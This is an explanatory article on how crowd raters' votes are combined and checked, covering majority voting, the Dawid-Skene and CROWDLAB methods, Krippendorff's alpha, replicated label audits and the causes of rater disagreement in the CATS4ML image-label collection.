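In an example from Parrish and colleagues, 13 members of the first panel answered no to the label "firefighter", three answered yes and three were unsure. Thirteen is the fewest no votes that count as a clear no. By a standard calculation (the Wilson 95% interval), 13 votes out of 19 are compatible with about 46% to 85% of people answering no. On the second panel, which answered a differently worded question, only five of 14 raters judged that the label did not apply. The difference between 12 votes and 13 is therefore much less informative than the words "ambiguous" and "clear" suggest.

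### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote counts every rater equally, so it can be less accurate than the best rater alone. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 79% of the time.

If the accuracies are known, Bayes's rule gives the weight of each vote. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before the vote, the first rater (90% accurate) votes yes, and the other two (60% accurate) vote no. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true answer is yes, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though the majority voted no. It would take six no votes from raters with 60% accuracy to outweigh the first rater's yes.

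The starting probabilities matter too. If yes is correct for only one in ten pairs in the collection, its probability after the same three votes is 31%.

In practice nobody knows the raters' accuracies, because measuring them would require knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the accuracies and the right answers together. They were working on medical records, and their data included anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health on a four-point scale.

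Their method describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. This captures more than a single accuracy figure. If a rater says "bird" for 95% of birds but also for 40% of other things, a "bird" answer is only weak evidence that the image shows a bird, while a "not a bird" answer is strong evidence that it doesn't.

The calculation goes in a loop:

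1. Make a first guess at the probability of each answer for each picture. The shares of votes will do.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and use them to estimate each rater's confusion matrix, as well as how common each answer is in the collection.
3. Use the new matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each picture, as in the three-rater example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

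For step 2, suppose a rater said yes to three pictures, whose current probabilities of being a true yes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and no to a fourth, whose probability is 0.5. The four pictures count as 2.5 true yeses, and the rater said yes to 2.0 of them, so the estimated chance that this rater recognises a true yes is 80%. The same pictures count as 1.5 true noes, and the rater said yes to 1.0 of them, so the estimated chance that this rater mistakes a true no for a yes is 67%.

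Step 3 uses the formula

*P*(*k*) ∝ *π*<sub>k</sub> × *θ*<sub>1</sub>(*k*, *v*<sub>1</sub>) × *θ*<sub>2</sub>(*k*, *v*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Here *π*<sub>k</sub> is the share of pictures whose true answer is *k*, and *θ*<sub>j</sub>(*k*, *v*<sub>j</sub>) is the probability that rater *j* gives the answer *v*<sub>j</sub> when the true answer is *k*. The results are then scaled to add up to 100%.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through a case in which two of three raters choose the first of two categories. The method gives that category a probability of only 11%, partly because it is rarer and the third rater is more accurate. They also show that a rater who says yes to 90% of pictures, whatever they contain, has no effect on the result. A rater who always gives the wrong answer is as useful as one who is always right, provided there are not too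 many such raters.

That condition matters because the model would fit the votes equally well if every inferred answer were reversed and every accurate rater were treated as inaccurate, so the votes alone cannot determine which set of answers is right. Starting from the majority answers resolves this, but it relies on Condorcet's premise that raters are usually right. Researchers can instead start from some answers that people have checked more carefully. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models in this way, using 400 human labels to anchor the calculation.

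The loop can also settle on an answer that is better than all nearby ones but not the best overall, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) notes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that it often gives raters error rates of exactly 0 or 1. An estimated rate of zero means a single vote can rule out an answer completely, however everyone else voted. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, which carries roughly the weight of eight earlier ratings.

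A more basic problem is that the method assumes each rater's behaviour depends only on the true answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model treats raters' errors as independent once the truth is fixed. The model therefore can't account for a misleading picture that leads several raters to make the same mistake.

In the earlier example, one picture in six is misleading. Suppose half the pictures show a bird. Only 20% of raters say "bird" on a misleading picture of a bird, the same as on an easy picture of something else, so no amount of voting data can distinguish the two. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that raters are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. If five raters agreed, it would give a 99.9% probability that they were right, but the true probability is 83%.

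A later model called GLAD adds a number for how easy each picture is. It sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e<sup>−αβ</sup>), where *α* is the rater's skill and *β* is the ease of the picture. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1 and 55% of the time when *β* is 0.1. As long as *α* and *β* are positive, the probability stays above 50%, so GLAD can represent a picture that makes people guess but not one that leads most of them to the same wrong answer.

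### Letting a classifier vote

These methods use only the votes. In *CROWDLAB*, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) also use an image classifier's predictions, which can help when a picture has only one or two votes but resembles others that have more. They train the classifier on the majority answers and take the prediction for each picture from a copy that was not trained on that picture.

CROWDLAB takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the raters' votes. Each vote first becomes a set of probabilities. The label that the rater chose gets *P*, the average rate at which raters agree with the majority, and the other labels share the rest equally. A rater's weight is

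*w* = 1 − (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b*)

where *s* is the rater's rate of agreement with other raters, and *b* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A rater who does no better than that guess gets a weight of zero. The classifier's weight uses the same formula, with its agreement with the majority in place of *s*, and is then multiplied by the square root of the average number of votes per picture.

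Suppose three raters choose between "muffin" and "cupcake", *P* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5. One rater agrees with others 80% of the time, so their weight is 0.6, and votes "muffin". The other two agree with others 70% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.4, and vote "cupcake". On these votes alone, "muffin" gets (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 1.4 = 46%, so "cupcake" wins.

A classifier can be added to the votes. If it agrees with the majority on 90% of pictures and each picture has three votes, its weight is 0.8 × √3 = 1.39, almost as much as the three raters together. The classifier can then change the result even when the votes stay the same. If it gives "muffin" a probability of 90%, the combined figure for "muffin" is 68%. If it gives "cupcake" 90%, the figure for "muffin" is 28%.

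A majority vote can be a sensible way to produce labels. Goh and colleagues tested it on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, using mostly the votes of the least accurate raters. The better of their two classifiers was right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for the average rater. They also ranked the majority labels from most to least doubtful. Among the 100 most doubtful, errors were 21 times as common as in a random sample when the ranking used CROWDLAB, 15 times with Dawid–Skene and 6 times with simple agreement among raters.

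The advantage mostly disappeared with about 50 votes per picture, when the figures were 49 for CROWDLAB, 43 for simple agreement and 40 for Dawid–Skene. Wong and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons, of seven and seventeen methods, in which no method was consistently the best and majority voting was a reasonable baseline.

It is much less sensible to use CROWDLAB's answers to check the classifier that helped produce them. If the classifier that labelled the picture "muffin" were the one being checked, its own confidence would have overturned a 2–1 vote against it, and the count of its errors would be too low. The bias would be worst for confident mistakes on pictures with few votes, which are the errors that a search for unknown unknowns is meant to find.

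Using a different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. The six models in CATS4ML were all variants of one Google classifier. On the 6,564 pairs with a clear verdict, they were wrong 35% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been wrong on at most about 13 pairs, but they were all wrong on 710. A classifier from the same family would often have made the same mistake.

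The classifier can also repeat the raters' mistakes, because it learned from their majority votes. If most raters call bee-flies bees, the classifier will too, and its prediction will look like independent confirmation. Goh and colleagues use predictions for pictures the classifier has not trained on. This stops it from memorising individual answers, but it can still learn an error that many raters make.

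### One true label

The Dawid–Skene method, GLAD and CROWDLAB all assume that each picture belongs to exactly one category and that a rater who chooses another has made a mistake. Suppose ten raters, who are each 80% accurate, have to choose one label for a picture of a tape player with a cassette in it. Six choose "tape player" and four choose "cassette". Dawid–Skene gives "tape player" a probability of 94% and lowers its accuracy estimates for the four raters who chose "cassette", although their answer is also correct.

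Asking about one label at a time solves this problem, because raters can accept both "tape player" and "cassette". It does not help with the unbaked bagel. Suppose 12 of 19 raters accept the label "bagel" and the other seven reject it, because they disagree about when dough becomes a bagel. Under the 66% rule, the pair is ambiguous. Dawid–Skene, with the same 80% accuracy, gives "bagel" a probability of 99.9%, because each of the five surplus yes votes multiplies the odds by four. CROWDLAB instead averages the votes, and without a classifier it would give about 58%.

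Both figures are probabilities that "bagel" is the one right answer, assuming there is one. They don't estimate how many people would call the dough a bagel. Pullin and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, saying that the aim is to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". For the bagel, the share of yes votes, 63%, is more informative because it describes the raters without assuming that seven of them were wrong.

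## Whether a second panel would reach the same verdict

Nobody knows what share of all possible raters would call the unbaked dough a bagel, so nobody can calculate the chance that another 19 raters would reach a different verdict. The direct test is to show the same pictures to a second panel and compare the answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of comparisons in which two answers match. A panel of five gives ten comparisons per picture, because there are ten ways to pick two raters out of five. Suppose five raters judge whether the label "bird" fits four pictures:

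| Picture | Yes | No | Matching comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow on a branch | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Duck far out on a lake | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Roast chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| All four | 12 | 8 | 30 of 40 |

The percentage agreement is 75%. Some of those matches would have happened even if the raters had ignored the pictures, and chance agreement estimates how many. If we mix all 20 votes together and draw two, the probability that both are yes is 12/20 × 11/19, and the probability that both are no is 8/20 × 7/19. These add up to a chance agreement of 49.5%.

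Krippendorff's alpha combines the two figures:

*α* = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the four pictures, alpha is 1 − 0.25 / 0.505 = 0.51. An alpha of 1 means the answers always match, and an alpha of 0 means they match no more often than they would by chance. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, that alpha works for any number of raters, even when votes are missing.

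Researchers can calculate alpha from individual votes to measure inter-rater reliability, or from the majority verdicts of two separate panels to measure the reliability of the verdict. They need the second measure if they score a machine against majority verdicts.

When one answer dominates, percentage agreement can be high even though alpha is very low. In the invented figures below, two panels each judge 1,000 image-label pairs from a collection where half the labels are wrong and 1,000 from a collection where most are right.

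| | Half the labels wrong | Most labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels accept the label | 400 | 780 |
| Only one panel accepts it | 200 | 200 |
| Both panels reject it | 400 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 79% |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the second collection, 88% of all verdicts are yes, so two panels that each said yes at random 88% of the time would agree on 79% of the labels. If each panel rejected the label in half of the 200 disagreements, the second panel rejected 17% of the labels that the first rejected and 11% of those that the first accepted. Knowing that the first panel rejected a label therefore hardly helps to predict the second panel's verdict, which is a problem for anyone using the panels to find wrong labels.

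Critics object that alpha and similar measures are unfairly low when one verdict is much more common than the other. If both panels accept 970 labels, both reject 10 and they disagree about 20, they agree 98% of the time, but alpha is only 0.49. Alternatives such as Gwet's AC1 estimate chance agreement differently and give much higher values, 0.98 for this case and 0.75 for the second column of the table. The 0.75 seems misleading, since the two panels in that column mostly reject different labels. But a low alpha can also mean that the collection contains too few wrong labels to test whether the panels can find them, so it helps to report the percentage agreement and the chance agreement alongside alpha.

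Many fields expect an alpha of at least 0.6, following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider a fixed threshold unreasonable for crowd workers and subjective questions, partly because the result depends heavily on the mix of items. Meeting the threshold would not prove the answers right either, since two panels could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example by labelling a camel spider as a scorpion.

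### Repeating the vote on nine test sets

The audit by Northcutt and colleagues collected five votes on each label that a model had flagged as doubtful. Wong and colleagues repeated the voting for nine of the audit's ten test sets, leaving out a set of sounds because of technical problems. They copied the original task template, pay and rules for choosing workers, and checked details with the original team. They again collected five votes per item, for 13,353 items in all.

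To compare the results, they counted an answer as a yes if the worker chose the given label, and as a no if the worker chose the model's label, both or neither. The majority of the five answers then gave each study one verdict per item.

| Test set | Items | Alpha of individual votes, audit | Alpha of individual votes, repeat | Verdicts that matched | Alpha between verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
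| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 93 | −0.005 | −0.025 | 76.3% | 0.075 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 64.8% | 0.074 |
| IMDB reviews (text) | 1,310 | 0.144 | 0.077 | 59.0% | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 0.178 | 0.164 | 82.5% | 0.384 |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 0.245 | 0.231 | 76.7% | 0.387 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 79.9% | 0.428 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.377 | 0.348 | 86.0% | 0.526 |
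| Caltech-256 | 400 | 0.423 | 0.375 | 87.2% | 0.582 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 0.474 | 0.224 | 71.8% | 0.435 |

For the six image sets, the alpha between verdicts ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, all below the customary threshold of 0.6. For the three text sets, it was close to zero. The percentage of matching verdicts is not enough on its own, because some verdicts match by chance. About 76% matched for both the newsgroup messages and the QuickDraw doodles, but chance alone would have produced 74% for the messages and 62% for the doodles.

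Wong and colleagues describe the text results as statistically indistinguishable from zero. This clearly holds for the 93 newsgroup messages. The Amazon and IMDB sets are much larger, so a standard chi-squared test on the published figures would put their values slightly above chance, but an alpha of 0.07 is too low to make an individual verdict reliable.

Majority voting increased agreement for most of the image datasets. In CIFAR-10, for example, alpha rose from 0.18 for individual votes in the audit to 0.38 for majority verdicts. Majority voting could not help much with the text datasets because the workers' individual votes agreed so little.

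Even in the image sets, many verdicts changed between the two studies, including 28% of those in ImageNet (about 1,530 of 5,440 pictures). The overall share of accepted labels did not change significantly. A second panel can therefore produce a fairly similar estimate of how many labels are wrong while disagreeing about which ones.

These figures describe only the doubtful labels that the audit's model had flagged, not the test sets as a whole.

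The repeat also differed from the audit in its method, which matters most for ImageNet. The alpha of ImageNet's individual votes fell from 0.474 to 0.224, while no other test set's alpha fell by more than 0.07. The audit had not published the example pictures shown to its workers. Wong and colleagues tried several ways of choosing replacements, but the choice affected the results, so they reported the votes they had collected without examples. Most people can recognise a handwritten 7 without an example, but many would need one to tell two breeds of terrier apart. The ImageNet result therefore reflects a different task as well as a different panel, and the workers available on Mechanical Turk may also have changed in the intervening year.

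In a small pilot, Wong and colleagues recruited better-qualified workers, who had Mechanical Turk's "masters" status, at least 100,000 completed tasks and a 90% acceptance rate. Two panels of five judged each of about 100 randomly chosen items per test set. The alpha between the two panels' verdicts rose in all nine sets and passed 0.6 in four: Amazon reviews (0.64), QuickDraw (0.67), Caltech-256 (0.76) and CIFAR-100 (0.78).

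Some of that gain may have nothing to do with qualifications, because both panels in the pilot did the same task, whereas in the earlier comparison only one panel had seen examples. But the consistency of individual votes within a panel also rose, from 0.14 to 0.50 for the IMDB reviews, and that measure doesn't depend on a second panel.

For ImageNet, the alpha between verdicts barely seemed to improve, from 0.435 to 0.444, but with only 100 pictures, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.62. The alpha of individual votes was 0.488, slightly above the audit's 0.474 but more than double the repeat's 0.224. The repeat is the fairer comparison because its workers had no examples either.

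### Predicting a panel's reliability from its votes

Repeating every vote is expensive. When a panel's result is the average of its ratings, researchers can predict its reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

*R*<sub>k</sub> = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rating, *k* is the number of raters whose ratings are averaged, and *R*<sub>k</sub> is the reliability of that average. The formula assumes that each rating combines a part shared by all raters with a part specific to one rater, and that averaging reduces only the rater-specific part.

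Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula by twice repeating a well-known exercise in which 13 people rate each of 353 word pairs for similarity from 1 to 10. Between the two repeats, single ratings had an alpha of 0.574 and averages of 13 ratings had an alpha of 0.940. The formula predicts 0.946 for the averages from the single-rating figure. It also predicted the results well when Wong and Paritosh used only two ratings per word pair.

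Individual votes in the QuickDraw audit had an alpha of 0.245, so the formula gives 5 × 0.245 / (1 + 4 × 0.245) = 0.62 for a panel of five. The measured alpha between the majority verdicts was 0.39.

The two figures measure different things. The formula predicts how closely two panels' *average* votes agree, and a majority vote discards much of the information in the average. If three of five raters on one panel accept a label and two of five on the other do, the averages differ only slightly, at 0.6 and 0.4, but the majority verdicts are opposite.

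Suppose, for example, that the share of people who would accept a label varies evenly across a collection of pictures, so that a share near 10% is as likely as one near 50% or 90%. Individual votes then have an alpha of 0.33. The formula correctly predicts 0.71 for averages of five votes, but the majority verdicts of two five-person panels have an alpha of only 0.57.

A similar calculation can be done for QuickDraw. If the shares follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) that matches the alpha of the audit's votes and the proportion of labels that won a majority, two majority verdicts should have an alpha of about 0.46. The information lost in majority voting would then explain about two thirds of the gap between 0.62 and 0.39, and the missing examples and different workers may explain the rest. However, real opinions may not follow a beta distribution.

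Wong and Paritosh know of no standard coefficient for the reliability of majority votes on yes-or-no questions. Researchers who intend to keep the vote shares as soft labels can still use the Spearman–Brown formula to plan how many raters they need. If individual reliability is 0.245, they would need 13 raters for the average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Another method, the bootstrap, works for any rule, including the 66% rule in CATS4ML. For each picture, a computer draws votes at random from those already collected, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has an imitation panel of the original size. Repeating this many times shows how often the verdict changes. Wong and Paritosh say the bootstrap usually works best with 20 or more votes per item, although it gave 0.943 for their 13 word ratings, close to the measured 0.940. With three votes per picture, there are few votes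 to draw from, and if all three agree, every imitation panel will be unanimous too.

*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes a related way to choose the size of a panel. For each possible number of raters, the method randomly selects that many from the available raters 100 times and calculates the inter-rater reliability of each selection. This can show how many raters are needed for a stable estimate of reliability, but not how many are needed for stable verdicts, because adding raters of the same kind makes a majority more stable without making individual raters agree more.

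### When the second panel comes from somewhere else

The Spearman–Brown formula and the bootstrap both assume that the second panel resembles the first. To test this, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed a measure called cross-replication reliability. It works like alpha but compares only raters from different groups. Observed disagreement is the share of cases in which a rater from one group and a rater from the other give different answers about the same item. Expected disagreement comes from matching the same votes without regard to the item. Cross-replication reliability is then

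*κ*<sub>x</sub> = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose raters in one city say yes 60% of the time and raters in another say yes 40% of the time. Two votes drawn at random, one from each city, will match 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so the expected disagreement is 52%. If the raters actually disagree about 26% of the items, *κ*<sub>x</sub> is 0.5.

Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest made about four million judgments of facial expressions in the same set of videos. For "sadness", reliability was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between the two, so raters agreed across these cities nearly as well as within them.

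For "contentment", by contrast, reliability was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two. Raters in each city agreed fairly well with one another about which faces looked content, but their ratings were unrelated to those from the other city. A second panel from Kuala Lumpur would have largely confirmed the first, without showing that raters in Mexico City saw the faces differently.

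Agreement between two groups can be low because raters within each group disagree, even if the groups themselves do not differ. For "awe", agreement was only 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest, but it was also only 0.12 within each city. To allow for this, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo divide the agreement between the groups by the square root of the product of the two values within them. The result, 0.69 for "awe" and 0.91 for "sadness", estimates how similar the two cities' average answers would be if each had enough raters to remove the noise. The 0.69 deserves less trust than the 0.91 because it comes from dividing one small number by another.

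### More pictures or more raters

A team with money for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 pictures or 20 votes on each of 50. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that the best balance depends on what the team wants to measure. Their article for Google Research summarises a simulation study of this trade-off, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025).

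The simulations imitated real collections of human judgments about text, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. For each collection, they generated answers for a human panel and two machines. Machine A's answers followed the same distribution as the panel's, while machine B's followed a slightly distorted version, so A was better by design. The researchers then checked whether a test would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 votes, with up to 500 raters per item.

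They scored the machines in several ways. Accuracy compares only the most common answers, so if 60% of raters call a comment toxic and a machine does so 90% of the time, the machine counts as correct. Total variation compares the whole distribution of answers and gives a difference of 0.3 in this example. The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference between the machines, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

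| Simulated collection | Accuracy: votes needed | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: votes needed | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

For measuring accuracy, it was usually best to use the budget for more items rather than more raters per item. A larger panel makes the most common human answer more certain, but the simulated machines also answered each item many times, and B's most common answer was often right despite its extra noise. More raters and repeated answers therefore helped B catch up with A, while having fewer items made the scores vary more. In one set of runs with 2,500 votes, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. A collection with 12 possible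 answers was an exception and needed about 100 raters per item even for accuracy.

Total variation needed many raters because a few votes give only a rough idea of a distribution. With three raters, the yes share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. KL divergence, another measure that compares whole distributions, also did best with 100 to 300 raters in these three collections. For a fourth measure, which counts the items on which each machine comes closer to the humans, the best number of raters varied between 1, 20 and 60.

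But using ten raters per item instead of one, on the same budget, can give slightly worse results. In the same set of runs, total variation favoured A 86% of the time with one rater per item, 77% with ten, 82% with 100 and 87% with 250.

The recommended designs can also look odd in practice, since a budget of 500 votes with 80 raters per item covers about six items. That can be enough in a simulation where B's faults are spread over all the items. But a real image classifier may be nearly perfect on sparrows and fail on bird-shaped kites, and six photographs would probably include no kites. Pandita, Korn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of machine error or validate the results with newly collected data. An ordinary image classifier also gives the same picture the same scores every time, while the simulated machines' answers varied.

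In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, a companion study of ratings on numerical scales, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. They mention earlier advice to collect one label each for more items, but that advice was about training a model, where the balance between more items and more labels per item also depends on label quality. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added wrong labels to MNIST's handwritten digits and found that relabelling old pictures instead of adding new ones helped more as the number of errors rose.

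These simulations treated the votes on one item as unrelated to those on the next, but one person usually judges many items, and a rater who uses the word "toxic" freely will do so throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for such habits by resampling real votes while tracking who cast them. In a collection where the same raters had judged batches of 20 comments, the number of votes needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the average difference in vote shares, it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. The same problem would arise if one small group judged every photograph in an image collection, because adding photographs would not average out the group's habits.

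This favours using many pictures with few raters each to compare how often two classifiers match the majority. Many raters per picture make more sense for checking whether a classifier's confidence follows the division of human opinion. Neither result shows how many votes a team needs to decide whether a machine was wrong about one photograph. Votes on other photographs can help the team judge how reliable the raters are, but if the raters are split over a picture of a roast chicken, only more votes on that picture will show how a larger group would divide.

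## Why raters disagree about the same image

Raters in the United States, India and Canada disagreed in much the same way about whether the people in white coats in a picture were physicians. In each country, between 50% and 60% could not tell, and the rest divided between yes and no. For a drawing of a bird, the votes depended on the rater's country. Of the American raters, 92% accepted the label "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure.

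Both examples come from an analysis of CATS4ML by Parrish and colleagues, who look for the causes of disagreement in the item (the image-label pair), the rater and the task. This division comes from earlier work on text. In *The Three Sides of CrowdTruth*, Aroyo and Welty (2014) found that they could identify careless workers better if they also allowed for unclear sentences and categories. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) connects the idea to a triangle in a 1923 book by Ogden and Richards. The triangle links a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it.

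In one set of examples, workers read medical sentences and named the relation between two terms. One sentence says that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence never states it, and the workers disagreed about whether it expressed that relation. In another sentence, about a drug and a disease, some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect" because the two categories overlap, even though the sentence is clear enough.

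For images, Parrish and colleagues treat an unclear label as part of the item, along with the picture, and use "task" to mean the wording of the question and the way raters answer it.

### Two estimates of what matters most

Parrish and colleagues tried to measure the three causes in two ways, and the results do not give the same ranking.

The analysis began with a mixed-effects model that predicts whether a rater will answer yes, as opposed to no or unsure. The baseline version uses only each rater's general tendency to say yes and each pair's general tendency to attract yes votes. Other versions add the rater's country, the wording of the task or the name of the label. The models were compared by AIC, a score that combines a model's misfit with a penalty for complexity, so a lower score is better.

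Adding the country reduced the AIC by 35 points, adding the task reduced it by 42, and adding the label name reduced it by 7,642. All three improvements were statistically significant, but with more than 300,000 votes even a tiny effect would be, so the size of the improvement is more informative. By that measure, the label name matters far more than the country or the task.

A model that included the label name, the wording and the country was only slightly better than one with the label name alone. But when Parrish and colleagues let the effects depend on one another, the AIC fell by another 10,428 points. The effect of the wording or the country therefore varies from label to label. If a change of wording produces more yes votes for "bird" and fewer for "lipstick", the two shifts can cancel out in the average. Parrish and colleagues did not analyse these interactions in detail, which they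 acknowledge as a limitation in their 2023 preprint.

Their other method was variance partitioning. They first predicted each answer from the identity of the rater alone, then examined how much of the remaining error the country, label and task could explain. Together they explained 15.9%. A factor's unique share is the part that no combination of the other factors can explain:

| Factor | Unique share of the remaining variation |
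|---|---|
| Task | 7.9% |
| Label name | 5.7% |
| Country | 1.0% |
| Shared between factors | about 1.3% |
| Unexplained | 84.1% |

The task ranks first by this method. The difference may arise partly because the method measures how predictable the votes were, rather than how often raters said yes. If someone answers yes 90% of the time, a model based only on how often that person gives each answer will usually be right. It will do much worse with someone who uses yes, no and unsure equally often. The task could therefore explain part of the error because raters on one task gave more lopsided answers, even if the wording never changed anyone's answer about a particular image.

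The 1% for country is also hard to interpret. Each rater worked in one country and on one task, so accounting for each rater's habits first also removes most of any average difference between countries. If every Indian rater answered "unsure" unusually often, the analysis would attribute this mainly to individual habits.

The table doesn't include the picture as a factor. "Label name" records only which of the 23 labels a pair has, so a sparrow on a branch and a roast chicken count as the same if both are labeled "bird". Differences between pictures with the same label must be part of the unexplained 84%, and they are probably large. When raters were asked directly whether a label applied, their votes had an alpha of 0.47, which means roughly that the pair accounted for 47% of the variation.

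### Asking about the picture or about the machine

In CATS4ML, two panels judged most of the same image-label pairs, which gives an unusual chance to see how the task affects raters' answers. One panel answered a direct question about the picture, and the other answered a question about the machine. Several things besides the wording also differed between the panels.

| | Direct question | Machine question |
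|---|---|---|
| What raters judged | Whether the label applies | Whether the machine was correct |
| Raters per pair | 19, from the US, India and Canada | 14 other people, from the US and India |
| Pairs | All 10,668 | 8,326, chosen for disagreement |
| Preparation | No special training | Guidelines defining seven kinds of machine error |
| Machine's answer | Hidden | Shown |
| Follow-up | None | Main reason for any machine error |
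| Changing earlier answers | Impossible | Possible |

The comparison covers 8,325 pairs. After Parrish and colleagues had converted the answers about the machine into answers about the label, the 66% rule produced these verdicts:

| Verdict on the direct question | Machine question: clear yes | Machine question: clear no | Machine question: ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 | 3,184 |
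| Clear no | 9 | 845 | 614 | 1,468 |
| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 | 3,673 |
| Total | 4,284 | 1,176 | 2,865 | 8,325 |

The verdict changed for 2,979 pairs, or 35.8%. Only 15 of them switched between clear yes and clear no. The rest changed between a clear verdict and an ambiguous one, and a few votes are often enough to cause that.

The machine question produced more clear verdicts, 5,460 compared with 4,652. Chance and the choice of pairs probably account for some of the increase. Suppose 75% of people would say yes to a pair and nobody would be unsure. A panel of 19 would call it ambiguous about 17% of the time, and a panel of 14 asked the same question would return a clear yes 74% of the time. Parrish and colleagues selected pairs for the machine question partly because raters had disagreed about them, so they would have included many pairs that had narrowly missed a clear verdict.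 They left out about 2,340 pairs, mostly or entirely ones with a clear verdict, some of which would have become ambiguous.

In the table, 1,886 ambiguous pairs became clear on the machine question, while 1,078 clear pairs (23%) became ambiguous. If the omitted pairs had also become ambiguous 23% of the time, the second number would have been about 1,620. That is still below 1,886, but most of the gap would be gone. The smaller panel does not explain the increase in clear pairs either, because it required a slightly larger share of matching votes, ten out of 14 (71%) compared with 13 out of 19 (68%) for the larger panel.

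The raters who answered the machine question were probably more willing to accept the labels. That question produced 1,100 more clear yes verdicts and 292 fewer clear no verdicts. Only 15% of the pairs with a clear yes no longer had one on the machine question, compared with 42% of the pairs with a clear no. Chance and selection don't explain this pattern, because leaving out pairs with clear verdicts should have made both kinds appear to increase.

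The guidelines for the machine question may be one reason. They listed "artistic depiction of the label" and "unexpected or atypical depiction" among the kinds of machine error. If a machine finds no bird in a painting of a bird, this list gives raters a reason to call the machine wrong, which counts as a yes for "bird". Raters on the direct question had no special guidance on whether paintings counted. In one example, an artistic picture of a bird was ambiguous on the direct question but a clear yes on the machine question, where 79% of raters gave artistic depiction as a reason for the machine's error.

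Raters may also have used "unsure" less often on the machine question. Parrish and colleagues randomly chose one picture to illustrate each of the six ways a verdict could change. On average, 25% of the votes on those pictures were "unsure" with the direct question and 4% with the machine question. Six pictures are too few to establish the size of the effect, but fewer "unsure" votes would make clear verdicts more common.

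### Why agreement fell while clear verdicts rose

The machine question produced more clear verdicts than the direct question, but the alpha of its individual votes was only 0.20, compared with 0.47. This can happen because alpha measures how much votes depend on the picture, while the 66% rule only counts votes. If every picture had an 80% chance of getting a yes from each rater, a panel of 14 would return a clear yes 87% of the time. Alpha would still be about zero, because knowing which picture a rater was judging would not help to predict the vote.

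CATS4ML may contain a milder version of this. Clear yes verdicts outnumbered clear no verdicts by 3.6 to 1 on the machine question, and by 2.2 to 1 for the same pairs on the direct question. The greater imbalance would raise chance agreement and lower alpha, as in other lopsided collections.

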